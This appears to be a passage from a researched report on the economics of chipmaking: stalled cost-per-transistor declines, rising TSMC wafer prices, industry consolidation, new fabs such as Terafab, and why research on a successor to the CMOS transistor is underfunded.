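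Yield matters most for very large chips. With one randomly scattered defect per ten square centimetres, a chip of one square centimetre has a 90% chance of having no defects, compared with 44% for a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, at 8.14 square centimetres. Each working transistor on the large chip costs about twice as much as on the small one, although makers recover some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

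### The dispute over 28 nanometres

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. Each new generation had previously cut the cost by about 30%. At an industry conference in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented data showing that it had stayed roughly flat since 28 nanometres. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports that, by Google's figures, transistors cost slightly more at "5 nm" and "3 nm" than at 28. In Semiconductor Digest, Or-Bach described Shah's statement as confirmation. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion because his company sells an alternative to shrinking transistors.

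*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a dissertation on the industry's institutions, records that from 2013 firms presented conference data showing a higher cost per transistor below 28 nanometres. *Exploiting Challenges of Sub-20 nm CMOS for Affordable Technology Scaling* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) reproduces an Nvidia chart in which wafer prices climb steeply below 20 nanometres and an IBM chart in which the cost per logic gate rises below 22 nanometres. EUV lithography was not yet ready, so chipmakers had to use repeated exposures with the older light, which added processing steps.

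Market data also suggest rising costs but are harder to interpret. EEJournal (2018) describes figures from the research firm IC Insights in which a foundry's revenue per wafer slightly more than doubles between 28 nanometres and the group "20 nanometres and below". The wafers were the same size, so transistor density had to more than double to keep the cost per transistor from rising. But that group includes several generations, and the latest of them fitted far more than twice as many transistors into the same area as the 28-nanometre process. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of rising wafer prices than of rising transistor costs.

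Intel maintained that its own cost per transistor was still falling. Khan suggests that Intel's unusual manufacturing processes may explain the difference. Intel mostly made its own processors, in very large numbers and on processes tuned to them, so Intel and the foundries' customers could both have been right about their own costs.

Flamm tested the Intel case further, using the company's published information, list prices and retail prices. An earlier study had found that Intel's processor prices, adjusted for quality, were still falling as fast as ever. Flamm concluded that this result most likely came from variables missing from the study's statistical model. Prices of memory chips, foundry-made chips and Intel's desktop processors were all falling much more slowly than before. Overall, Flamm judged that the historical decline in manufacturing cost had greatly weakened over the previous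 decade, but did not claim that it had stopped.

Another reply is that cost per transistor is the wrong measure because buyers want computation, and Khan notes that the "cost per function" has continued to fall. The N2 figures show how this can happen. If a transistor costs 4% more but runs 10 to 15% faster at the same power, the cost per unit of speed falls by 5 to 10%, which is a real gain for customers who can use the speed. An older generation that halved the cost of a transistor and made it 1.4 times as fast cut the cost per unit of speed by 64%. New nodes can therefore still be worth buying, but on these figures the improvement is much smaller than it used to be.

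The evidence suggests that the automatic saving of about 30% per node ended for foundry customers at around 28 nanometres. A steady rise in cost since then is less well established, because the comparison depends on chip size, yield and the age of the processes being compared.

### What the 2026 prices imply

According to 董, TSMC raised the price of some N3 wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026. Customers who paid the full increase paid 15% more per transistor for the same technology. If N2 wafers still cost 10 to 20% more than N3 wafers after the increase, an N2 transistor costs 10 to 20% more than an N3 transistor did before it.

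Press reports agree that prices will rise again in 2027 but disagree on how much:

- In July, Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported baseline rises of 5 to 10% on advanced nodes, with a further 10 to 15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered.
- In October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relayed a Korean report of an extra 6 to 8% on the most advanced wafers, on top of rises of 10 to 20% already decided.
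- In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that foundries, including TSMC, were telling chip designers to expect rises of 10% to more than 20%.

A 10% rise would take an N2 wafer to $33,000. It would offset about two-thirds of the density gain from N3 to N2.

These prices can rise faster than manufacturing costs. TSMC reportedly attributes the 2027 increase to higher manufacturing and electricity costs. But 金融界 also reports that N2 orders have exceeded plans by so much that the company raised its wafer target by 15 to 20%, and that some customers cannot get more capacity. Part of the increase therefore reflects scarcity and could reverse if supply catches up.

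Bajarin's model estimates the manufacturing cost itself. It puts the cost of making a billion transistors on a very large AI chip at about $5.4 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. Capital costs alone cannot explain this doubling. Capital per wafer rises about 1.8-fold between the two processes, but TSMC's claims imply that density rises about 1.25-fold from N3E to A16 alone. Capital per transistor therefore rises less than 1.5-fold, and the rest must come from lower yield, more expensive processing or the wafer prices in the model. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. Large AI chips are also the worst case, because they lose the most to defects.

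### Forecasts of an economic limit

Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, expected economic limits to slow the growth in transistor counts before physical limits stopped it. In 1975, Moore had seen that the gains from clever layout were running out, and they argued that growth free of economic limits might end next. Slower growth would delay reaching a physical barrier by some years.

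Density growth has slowed sharply, even though production gates are still much longer than the shortest that have worked in the laboratory. Rising costs are part of the reason, but contacts that cannot shrink and SRAM cells that barely shrink would have slowed density growth even with unlimited budgets.

In June 2009, Len Jelinek of the research firm iSuppli made a more precise forecast, which proved wrong. According to Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), he expected that below 20 to 18 nanometres, tools would cost too much for volume production to pay for them. Yet processes from "7 nm" to "3 nm" now bring in most of TSMC's wafer revenue.

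Jelinek's reasoning about fixed costs was sound for a firm with a modest market share. It failed for the industry as a whole because production became concentrated in a few very large factories and new customers were willing to pay more. Khan describes smartphones, which people replaced every few years, as one reason to keep building new factories. Bajarin argues that AI chips now provide that reason, and that without them rising costs might have caused a broad pause, or at least a drastic slowdown, at the leading edge.

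Scaling reaches its economic limit at different times for different products. The buyer of an AI chip compares its price with the revenue of a whole data centre, and will pay extra for a chip that does more work per watt. The maker of a cheap controller gains little from more speed or density, so it stays on an old process. Chiplets let designers pay for the newest process only where it helps, although Tom's Hardware notes that chiplet-based products tend to use more power and depend on expensive packaging. Higher prices are putting pressure on low-end chips. According to TechSpot, some Taiwanese design firms are prepared to drop products or leave markets if their customers refuse to share the cost.

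### From 29 firms to three

VLSI Research, cited by Khan, counted 29 firms with factories at the process frontier in 2001 and 8 in 2015. *The Future of Semiconductors*, in Communications of the ACM, used a narrower definition and counted four major manufacturers (Intel, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and Samsung), down from nearly two dozen two decades earlier. GlobalFoundries has since left, so three firms now make leading-edge logic chips.

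The number of leading-edge chipmakers has shrunk mainly because of the fixed cost of each new generation. By Bajarin's figures for N2, the capital cost per wafer is about $19,000 to $20,000 in a half-full factory and about half that in a full one. The difference of nearly $10,000 is about a third of the wafer's selling price. A smaller firm still has to match the larger firm's price, so it earns less and has less to spend on the next node. When it falls behind, customers place their next designs elsewhere, which leaves its factory even emptier.

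Changes in the market made this worse. Khan points out that smartphone chips use processes as advanced as those for personal computer chips but sell for much less, because phone makers keep most of the profit. Manufacturing equipment suppliers also merged or left the business, and consolidation left fewer chipmakers with a reason to fund long-range research.

GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing smaller nodes for economic reasons, even though the next one was within reach. The company was formed in 2009, when the processor maker AMD spun off its factories with money from Abu Dhabi. In August 2018, it suspended its 7-nanometre process indefinitely. It said the decision was financial rather than technical, because too few customers wanted to pay for 7-nanometre designs to justify the investment. AMD moved its 7-nanometre products to TSMC, and GlobalFoundries put its engineers to work on improving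 its 14- and 12-nanometre processes and on specialised chips such as those for radio. It is still a large foundry, and its equipment for older processes can earn money for many years without the expense of a new generation every two or three.

Two of the three remaining firms have also struggled. Samsung's foundry business has lost money since 2022, according to 董, although demand from customers who cannot get capacity at TSMC has recently allowed it to raise prices. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung had about 7% of global foundry revenue and TSMC about 73%. Intel, which had made its 14A process conditional on outside customers, looked more secure by May 2026. TechSpot reported that Intel planned trial production of 14A in 2028 and volume production in 2029, and had begun developing two further generations. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that several potential customers were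 interested but did not name them.

With so few suppliers, customers have little bargaining power. Apple and Nvidia have reserved almost all of TSMC's N2 and N3 capacity. TSMC also reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer and demands cash for orders above it. A smaller designer may therefore be unable to get a chip made even when the chip would be profitable.

### Rapidus, SMIC and Terafab

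Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, is trying to enter the market directly at "2 nm" with technology developed with IBM. It announced working prototype transistors in 2025 and has aimed for mass production in 2027. *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus hopes to undercut the established firms on price. That will be difficult for a newcomer with few customers, because an underused factory has a higher cost per wafer. Unless orders arrive quickly, the government or investors would have to subsidize the low prices.

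SMIC, China's largest foundry, took about 5% of worldwide foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with older machines and repeated exposures. It has produced "7 nm" chips for Huawei this way, and Tom's Hardware cited a 2024 Financial Times report that "5 nm" chips would follow. The extra steps raise costs and lower yield. But the kind of competitive disadvantage that drove GlobalFoundries out of leading-edge chipmaking matters less for SMIC, because Huawei cannot simply take its designs to TSMC, and the Chinese state has reasons other than profit to support production.

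Terafab, a project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, is the most ambitious of the planned entrants. It would make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site in Texas. Musk's team would build and run the factory using Intel's 14A technology under licence, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). The same report describes talks in which TSMC would help build and maintain the factory in return for the use of some of its capacity, but would not license TSMC's own processes. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering equipment.

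*Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that construction started at Tesla's Austin site in April 2026 and that a larger production complex in Grimes County has a planned initial investment of $16.8 billion. By Bajarin's estimate for N2, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for only about 28,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, even if none of it were spent on memory or packaging. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital in 2026 alone.

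Terafab's stated goal is to produce enough chips each year to draw a combined one terawatt of power. If each chip were like the 700-watt H100, that would take about 1.4 billion chips a year. At most 87 chips of that size fit on a wafer, so Terafab would need at least 1.4 million wafers a month, more than 45 times what the initial investment could support. Chips that drew twice the power per unit of area would halve the number of wafers.

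Musk expects Terafab to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). Intel, which is licensing its 14A process to Terafab, is not due to begin its own volume production of 14A until 2029. To meet Musk's date, Terafab would have to reach volume production of 14A before Intel does, or start with the older 18A process, which Musk said in April the project would also use.

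## How consolidation and investor pressure affect risky research

None of the companies now trying to join TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge proposes a new kind of switch. They all plan to make MOSFETs. A successor to CMOS would have to come from research with no product in sight, and a familiar argument holds that the industry spends too little on it:

1. Replacing CMOS requires long research with an uncertain outcome.
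2. The results spill over to rivals, who benefit without having paid.
3. Firms used to get round this by sharing the cost, but consolidation has left fewer of them to share it.
4. Investors discount distant returns, so managers prefer projects that pay off within a few years.
5. The industry therefore spends less on a successor than the research would be worth.

The need for long-term research and the spillovers from it are easy to document. The effect of consolidation is less clear, because chipmakers cut back their most speculative research in the 1980s and 1990s, when the industry had many more companies. The effect of investor pressure is even harder to measure, because Intel, the usual example, increased its research budget in the same years that it returned large sums to shareholders.

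### The argument in numbers

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion now and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a better switch, which would earn the industry $40 billion 15 years from now. The expected return is $4 billion. For an investor who wants 5% a year, that return is worth $1.92 billion today, so the programme is worth funding. At 10% a year it is worth $0.96 billion, slightly less than the programme costs, and at 15% it is worth $0.49 billion.

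Suppose four firms would share the benefit equally, whoever paid. Even at 5%, each would receive only $0.48 billion from a programme costing $1 billion, so none would fund it alone. If all four split the cost equally, each would pay $0.25 billion and receive $0.48 billion.

Consolidation to three firms leaves the return on each dollar unchanged, since each firm pays $0.33 billion and receives $0.64 billion. Three firms should also find it easier to agree than thirty. A monopolist would receive the full $1.92 billion and could fund the programme by itself.

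Consolidation can also do harm. Each remaining firm has to risk more money on a programme that fails nine times in ten. Firms that leave the leading edge stop contributing, although many of them will use the results later. Competition also passes much of the benefit to chip buyers through lower prices, and an agreement among chipmakers does not recover the share that goes to buyers.

### What a research budget contains

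Chipmakers report one figure for research and development. Intel spent $16.5 billion in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel will cancel 14A and following nodes*. This covers processor design, manufacturing process development and long-range research, and Intel does not publish how much goes to each.

Total research spending is a poor guide to spending on risky research. Khan found that the industry spent a significantly higher share of sales on research in the 2000s than in earlier decades, which is good evidence that chipmakers did not neglect research. But Khan links the increase to the rising difficulty of equivalent scaling, with its new materials, design constraints and lithography problems, and the money went mainly towards extending CMOS.

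Firms pooled very little money to look for a replacement for the CMOS transistor. Members of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, the industry's main joint search for a new switch, each paid about $1 million a year in dues, or about one ten-thousandth of Intel's average annual research budget between 2011 and 2015. This leaves out what the firms spent on such work in their own laboratories, but even a hundred times the dues would have been only 1% of Intel's budget.

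### Long development times and spillovers

Even improvements to the existing transistor take a long time to get from laboratory to factory. High-k insulators took Intel about a decade. EUV lithography took more than 30 years from the first experiments in the 1980s to volume production in 2018 and 2019. A new switch would also need new circuit designs, design software and manufacturing tools. Khan adds that a switch made of a new material would devalue much of what established firms know about making silicon ones, a loss that newcomers would not face.

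Copper wiring is the standard example of a spillover. IBM spent decades on the basic research needed to replace aluminium with copper on chips. Within a few years of its success, other chipmakers were using copper in production, including many that had never done basic research on it. Khan, drawing on work by the management scholar Kwanghui Lim, attributes this rapid spread to the industry's shared knowledge and joint research bodies. Those bodies let companies share the cost of research, but they also spread the results faster, which weakened the incentive to do such research alone.

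IBM still gained a lead of some years from copper, so spillovers did not eliminate its return. Spillovers also vary with the technology. Rivals can buy a machine or hire a supplier that knows a new step, but the detailed knowledge needed for high yield is harder to transfer, and several firms have failed to match TSMC's yields with much the same equipment. No one can say in advance how easily rivals could copy a successor to CMOS.

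### The industry's shared research bodies

Khan's 2017 study is the most detailed account of how chipmakers shared research. It is based on archives of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) and interviews with industry researchers, professors and programme managers. Many interviewees ran or received money from the programmes under discussion, so they had reason to think the funding too small, but the dates and membership records do not depend on their opinions.

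| Body | Start | Main work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC | 1982 | Pays for university research out of members' dues | Full membership has fallen since the early 1990s |
| imec | 1984 | Belgian centre that develops processes with chipmakers and toolmakers | Now does much of its work as contracts for single clients |
| SEMATECH | 1987 | Helped American toolmakers improve manufacturing equipment | Stopped operating as a separate body in 2015 |
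| Industry roadmap, later the ITRS | 1992, international from 1998 | Forecast technical needs 15 years ahead | Last edition dated 2015; the IEEE runs a successor |

American firms set up the SRC and SEMATECH because Japanese rivals were beating them. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had more than 80% of the market for DRAM, then the industry's largest product. Fourteen American manufacturers formed SEMATECH, and Congress authorised $100 million a year for it, which the members matched.

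SEMATECH's members could not agree on what to share, as smaller firms wanted to develop manufacturing processes together and larger ones preferred to strengthen equipment suppliers. The consortium dropped joint work between competitors and concentrated on the suppliers. Between 1985 and 1991, the Japanese advantage in yield fell from 50% to 9%, and by 1993 American firms again led the world market. Khan gives SEMATECH only part of the credit, since American firms had also left the DRAM business, trade policy had changed and Japan was in recession.

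These bodies declined in stages. Federal money for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and by 1999 both SEMATECH and the SRC had admitted foreign members. Intel and Samsung later pulled out of SEMATECH's effort to introduce 450-millimetre wafers, which then stalled. After its largest members left, SEMATECH lost its independence, and what remained became part of a college in Albany, New York. SEMATECH and the SRC stopped supporting the ITRS after the 2013 edition, and the American industry association withdrew after the next edition. The organisers explained that the industry no longer followed a single path.

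At the same time, the SRC and imec began offering what Khan calls "customization" programmes. A member earmarks its money for a particular project, so part of a shared laboratory works as a private contractor. The research still gets done, but other firms learn less from it.

Consolidation explains some of the decline in the SRC's full membership. A firm that has stopped buying the newest machines has little use for a consortium that develops the newest manufacturing steps. But the decline began in the early 1990s, about a decade before the steep drop in the number of leading-edge manufacturers after 2001. Khan points to another cause, the rise of "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay a foundry to make them. Two-thirds of the American chip start-ups founded between 1978 and 1987 had no factory, and most of the new fabless firms never joined the SRC. More recently, large buyers such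 as Apple, Amazon and Google have begun designing their own chips but have also shown little interest in joining. When the SRC began, the biggest buyers of chips were computer makers such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which were among its first members.

Many companies in the industry would gain from a better switch, and many of them are very rich, but few belong to the organizations that would share the cost of finding one.

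### Who paid for risky research before

Even at their height, the industry's shared research bodies did little research on a successor to CMOS. The roadmap projected existing CMOS trends and listed the obstacles to continuing them. Khan found that the roadmap drew professors towards the industry's short-term problems, because they could justify a grant by pointing to an obstacle on the list. In the late 1990s, the SRC set up a programme in which professors could follow their own, more creative ideas, with money from chipmakers, toolmakers and the Defense Department, but its projects stayed within silicon CMOS for much of the following decade.

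Corporate laboratories had done the more speculative work. They shrank well before the industry consolidated:

- Bell Labs changed direction after the break-up of its parent, AT&T, in the early 1980s.
- General Electric bought the electronics company RCA in 1986 to obtain its television network, NBC, and gave up RCA's Sarnoff laboratory.
- IBM tied its basic research more closely to products after its losses in the early 1990s.
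- Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory in the 1990s, ending a programme on transistors that used quantum effects. The researchers moved to universities, where the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, continued to fund many of them.

Intel had never had a central laboratory. Its founders preferred to experiment on the factory floor.

Khan attributes the cuts to rising development costs, shorter product cycles and tougher competition, all of which made it harder for a firm to profit from its own research. Competition therefore caused some of the cuts that people now blame on consolidation. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, belonged to a telephone monopoly that could recover the cost of research from its customers, but a competitive industry could not support many laboratories like that.

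A study that the industry commissioned after its 1994 roadmap found too little long-term funding even for the obstacles the roadmap had already identified. Consolidation later weakened the industry's joint research bodies, but chipmakers had not been funding the search for a new switch generously even before most of the firms disappeared.

### Whether fewer firms can do more

When an industry consolidates into fewer, larger firms, each may capture enough of the benefit to pay for research that used to need a consortium. Several consortia worked on EUV in the early 2000s. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung instead funded the supplier directly, buying a combined 23% of ASML, the Dutch company developing EUV machines, and promising about €1.4 billion over five years towards its research.

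The three firms invested even though ASML remained free to sell the EUV machines to any chipmaker, including those that had contributed nothing. They judged the machines worth paying for even if competitors also benefited. Intel, which paid the most, was slower than the other two to use EUV in production.

This case is limited evidence about a successor to CMOS, because by 2012 EUV had working prototypes, an obvious use and a small group of customers who knew they would need it. The money helped to finish an expensive development whose basic physics was settled. The agreement also covered machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry later abandoned.

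TSMC is now the closest the industry has to a monopolist. Its researchers publish work on channel materials only a few atoms thick, which suggests that a dominant firm still looks beyond silicon. TSMC does not disclose how much it spends on such work, so outsiders can't tell whether its dominance has increased or reduced total spending. A dominant firm also has a reason to pursue a replacement for CMOS slowly, because it would compete with the firm's own factories.

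### Share buybacks

A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to the investors who sell and raises earnings per share for those who stay. William Lazonick and Matt Hopkins argued in *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2021) that Intel fell behind TSMC and Samsung partly because it spent so much on buybacks. They also criticised paying executives in shares, because those executives gain when the share price rises.

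| Intel's spending, billions of dollars | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 53 | 66 |
| Factories and equipment | 50 | 67 |
| Share buybacks | 36 | 45 |
| Dividends | 22 | 27 |

In the first of these periods, Intel's buybacks and dividends together equaled 102% of its net income. Over the full ten years, Intel spent $81 billion on buybacks, more than two-thirds of what it spent on research.

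These figures show that Intel could have spent more on research, but not that buybacks reduced its research budget, which rose by a quarter between the two periods and was larger than the buybacks in both. It is also unclear whether more money would have prevented Intel from losing its manufacturing lead. Its "10 nm" process arrived about three years late because it relied on too many difficult steps at once, including repeated exposures with older lithography tools.

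Defenders of buybacks add that investors can put the cash into other companies, perhaps ones with better ideas. That argument is weaker for research on a successor to CMOS, because few other companies were working on one and venture capital was leaving the chip business at the time.

The stronger argument against the buybacks is their timing. Chipmakers need large sums at irregular intervals, and Intel ran short of cash when it tried to catch up. It suspended its dividend in 2024. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel for about 10% of its shares. The Japanese investor SoftBank added $2 billion and Nvidia added $5 billion. In August 2026 Intel sold $20 billion of new shares (Martin 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). These four sums total about $36 billion, less than half of what Intel spent on its own shares in the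 2010s. In hindsight, Intel would have been better off keeping some of the buyback money, although its directors could not have known how the decade would turn out.

Long-range research probably suffered less from this than factories did. Intel had chosen to do without a central laboratory long before the buybacks.

### Activist investors

An activist investor buys a stake in a company and then presses its managers to change course. In December 2020 the hedge fund Third Point, which reportedly held a stake of almost $1 billion in Intel, wrote to Intel's chairman, urging the company to consider whether to keep both designing and manufacturing chips. The fund was not simply demanding cash, since it also complained that Intel had lost its manufacturing lead and was losing talented engineers.

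About two weeks later, Intel announced that Pat Gelsinger would become chief executive. Outsiders do not know how much the letter influenced the decision. Gelsinger rejected a split, announced a $20 billion plan to build two factories in Arizona, and stopped the buybacks. Intel thus spent much more on manufacturing after the pressure, although people usually fear that activists will make companies spend less.

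That policy lasted less than four years. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and its board forced Gelsinger out that December. Investors had lost more than half their money on Intel while TSMC's shares rose sharply, and they may have been right that Intel's plan was going badly, rather than short-sighted. Stock-market investors also supported ASML through two decades of delays to EUV, which suggests that they are sometimes willing to wait.

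Evidence from other industries is mixed. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang and colleagues followed American companies for five years after an activist hedge fund had intervened (*How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?*, 2018). The companies spent less on research but obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The gains were greatest in companies with varied research interests, which tended to concentrate on their main fields afterwards. A chipmaker that narrowed its research in this way might drop the search for a successor to CMOS, which lies outside its main field.

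### Intel's 14A decision

In July 2025, Intel warned in a filing with the US securities regulator that it might "pause or discontinue" its 14A process and the processes after it if it could not win "a significant external customer" for 14A. This is the clearest example of a technical programme depending on financial returns. Intel had never before admitted that it might leave the leading edge.

Intel cited fixed costs. In a statement quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue*, the company said that until 18A it could earn a reasonable return by making only its own products, but that the equipment for 14A costs so much more that it would also need outside orders. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel planned to use high-NA EUV machines for at least three layers of 14A. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, said he wanted customer commitments before buying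 equipment.

Intel expected to make most of its products on processes up to 18A-P until at least 2030, and as a fallback it could buy any more advanced chips from another foundry. It was therefore considering whether to stop developing more advanced processes, as GlobalFoundries did in 2018.

The threat receded during the following year, in several steps:

- In August 2025, the government's investment gave Intel money and a reason to keep its factories. The government can buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel ever gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.
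- In January 2026, Tan said in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that 14A was on schedule and that customers would begin choosing suppliers between the second half of 2026 and the middle of 2027.
- In July 2026, Tan announced that Intel had decided to "fully commit" to 14A. The July edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) schedules trial production for the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for 2028. Both dates are earlier than those Tan had given in May. Intel would now reach volume production in the year that Musk has set for Terafab.
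- In September 2026, TechSpot reported that Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm were evaluating 14A.
- In November 2026, Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. According to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, the unnamed customer will use 18A-P.

The November contract does not meet the condition that Intel set in 2025, because it is for a different process. It is also unclear how new the contract is, since the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P. Intel committed to 14A before announcing a large outside customer for it. Tan justified the decision by citing "encouraging external customer progress" and higher demand for Intel's own products. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million, or about 5%, of the foundry division's $5.8 billion in revenue,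 and the division lost $2.1 billion.

Intel dropped its condition when AI data centres began buying more processors than it could make. Within a year, its financial position and what it stood to lose by delaying had both changed. Intel also came to view the technology more favourably, reporting that 14A had fewer defects and better transistors than 18A had at the same stage.

14A uses gate-all-around MOSFETs, a known principle, and most of the money goes on equipment, so it is not risky research in the sense of the argument. Research on a new switch costs far less at first, so even a company that demands orders before building a factory can afford to fund some university projects. Funding is more at risk later, because moving a device from the laboratory into mass production would cost billions, with no existing customers to sign contracts. A company that would not pay for 14A without customers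 would be unlikely to pay for that. Khan similarly wrote in 2017 that the ability of IBM and Intel to commercialise a new device might depend on how well their other businesses did.

### Venture capital

Start-ups could in principle take the risks that large companies avoid, because they have no existing factories to protect and their investors expect most of them to fail. But Khan reports that only 36 chip companies received their first venture capital between 2007 and 2011, or about seven a year, compared with 44 in 2003.

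The 2008 financial crisis hit start-ups in every industry, but it explains only part of the drop, because the number of new chip companies worldwide appears to have begun falling around 2005. Designing a chip had become more expensive, and a software company could reach millions of users for much less. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money in about ten years, and developing high-k insulators alone took that long, even at a company that already had factories.

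Investors came back in the second half of the 2010s, when machine learning created a market for specialised chips. Start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova raised large sums. Nearly all of this money went into new chip designs built from ordinary transistors that a foundry could make. These companies took risks in design and marketing, but they depended on CMOS continuing to improve.

A few start-ups have taken on manufacturing. In October 2025 the American company Substrate announced that it had raised $100 million to develop X-ray lithography machines. Its investors backed an approach that the industry had tried and abandoned. Even if the machines work, they will print the same kind of transistor that existing machines do.

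### The CHIPS Act research money

When private firms spend too little on research because others share the benefit, economists usually recommend public money. The early chip industry depended on public money. Fritze, Cheetham and colleagues (2016), in *The Death of Moore's Law*, report that the military bought nearly all American integrated circuits in 1962 and still bought about 30% in 1968. Commercial demand then took over, and the Defense Department lost most of its influence.

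In 2017 Khan thought a large public research programme was unlikely. American governments had paid for chip research when the military needed it or when a foreign rival was ahead. Neither reason applied to the end of CMOS scaling, since chipmakers everywhere faced the same barriers. DARPA had moved much of its money from new kinds of switch to quantum computing, and public support for research beyond CMOS had stagnated.

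The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. Congress passed it mainly in response to a chip shortage and the concentration of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, so it fits Khan's pattern. About $39 billion was for building factories and $11 billion for research programmes at the Commerce Department, spread over five years. Another $2 billion went to the Defense Department, mainly for a network of regional prototyping centres. The act also barred companies from spending the grants on buybacks or dividends.

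The research money came to $2.2 billion a year, far more than the SRC had ever handled and about 11 times SEMATECH's $200 million budget, before adjusting for inflation. The largest part was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private body that would share equipment too expensive for universities and start-ups to buy. It was in effect a new SEMATECH with wider membership. Much of the rest was for packaging, which joins several chips into one product. Both were useful, but neither was mainly a search for a new switch.

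The Biden administration chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run the centre, and signed a long-term agreement with it days before leaving office in January 2025. Natcast planned an EUV facility in Albany, a design centre in California and a prototyping plant in Arizona. The Albany facility opened in July 2025.

In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement invalid, arguing that the previous administration had created Natcast unlawfully, and took back control of up to $7.4 billion. Natcast dismissed most of its staff soon afterwards. The dispute was about who should control the money, and Congress had not repealed the research programme. But Natcast, the shared body at the programme's centre, had lost its funding within three years of the act.

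The Commerce Department then began to fund individual companies in return for shares. In December 2025, it announced a preliminary agreement to give up to $150 million to xLight, a start-up chaired by Gelsinger, its executive chairman, that wants to use a particle accelerator as a more powerful light source for EUV machines. This research is riskier than most of what Natcast had planned, and a better light source could reduce the random errors in EUV printing. The public would also share in any profit. But other firms learn less from research at one company than from a shared laboratory, so the change weakens the part of public funding meant to deal with spillovers.

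Europe has kept more of the shared research model. In 2024 imec announced a €2.5 billion pilot line for processes beyond "2 nm", more than half of it publicly funded. Companies and universities can use it to test new materials and devices. As in the United States, the main aim is to extend CMOS.

### What AI demand pays for

Fritze and colleagues expected the smartphone market to saturate and saw no mass product ready to replace it. Without one, they argued, the industry would not build the tools and supply chains needed to stack chips in three dimensions, so the Defense Department should help develop them. It was sensible to expect that investment to depend on a mass product, but AI processors became one within a few years. Chipmakers have since spent heavily on stacking and advanced packaging for them, and customers often wait for capacity.

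The same demand has eased the financial pressure on Intel. In January 2026 the company expected its capital spending for the year to match or fall slightly below the $17.7 billion of 2025. By July it expected to spend more than $20 billion, and significantly more again in 2027. It expected operating expenses, which include research, to stay at about $16.5 billion, the same as in 2025 and 15% below 2024. Intel may have moved money towards research within that total, but the published figures show the extra money going into factories.

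In a shortage, a new factory can earn money within a few years from chips that customers are already asking for, while research on a new switch might earn nothing for 15 years. AI demand therefore raises the return on building factories instead of doing risky research. It also raises the eventual reward for successful research, because data centre owners are short of electricity and would pay well for a switch that used much less of it. Cloud companies and Nvidia can now afford to fund the search for such a switch on their own, and they would keep much of the saving.

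So far, chipmakers have mostly spent their new money on increasing supply. Martin reports that Intel is using the $20 billion from its August share sale to expand manufacturing capacity and expects its spending on equipment and key components to rise significantly over the next several quarters.

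## The search for a replacement for the CMOS transistor

Money is only one obstacle to replacing the CMOS transistor. Researchers have proposed alternative switches since the late 1950s, some with generous funding, but none has displaced the silicon transistor from general-purpose processors.

### What a replacement has to beat

A switch must work as part of a circuit before its speed and energy use matter. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (Nikonov and Young, 2013), a study from Intel, lists the conditions. The device's output must be strong enough to switch the next device, and it must not disturb the device's own input. The response must be sharp enough to turn a degraded signal back into a clean 0 or 1. Designers must also be able to build every logic function from such devices.

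Leo Esaki invented the tunnel diode at Sony in 1957, and Khan records that an entire panel at a 1960 circuits conference discussed building logic from it. But a tunnel diode has only two terminals, so its output affects its input, and no market for tunnel-diode logic developed.

A device that meets these conditions must also compete on speed, energy and size. It has to work at room temperature, tolerate small manufacturing differences, run reliably for years and preferably fit on the same wafer as ordinary CMOS. A billion CMOS transistors cost a few dollars to make, so the replacement must be cheap too. Shalf and Leland add that it must keep improving as it shrinks, since a device with only a one-time advantage would soon fall behind.

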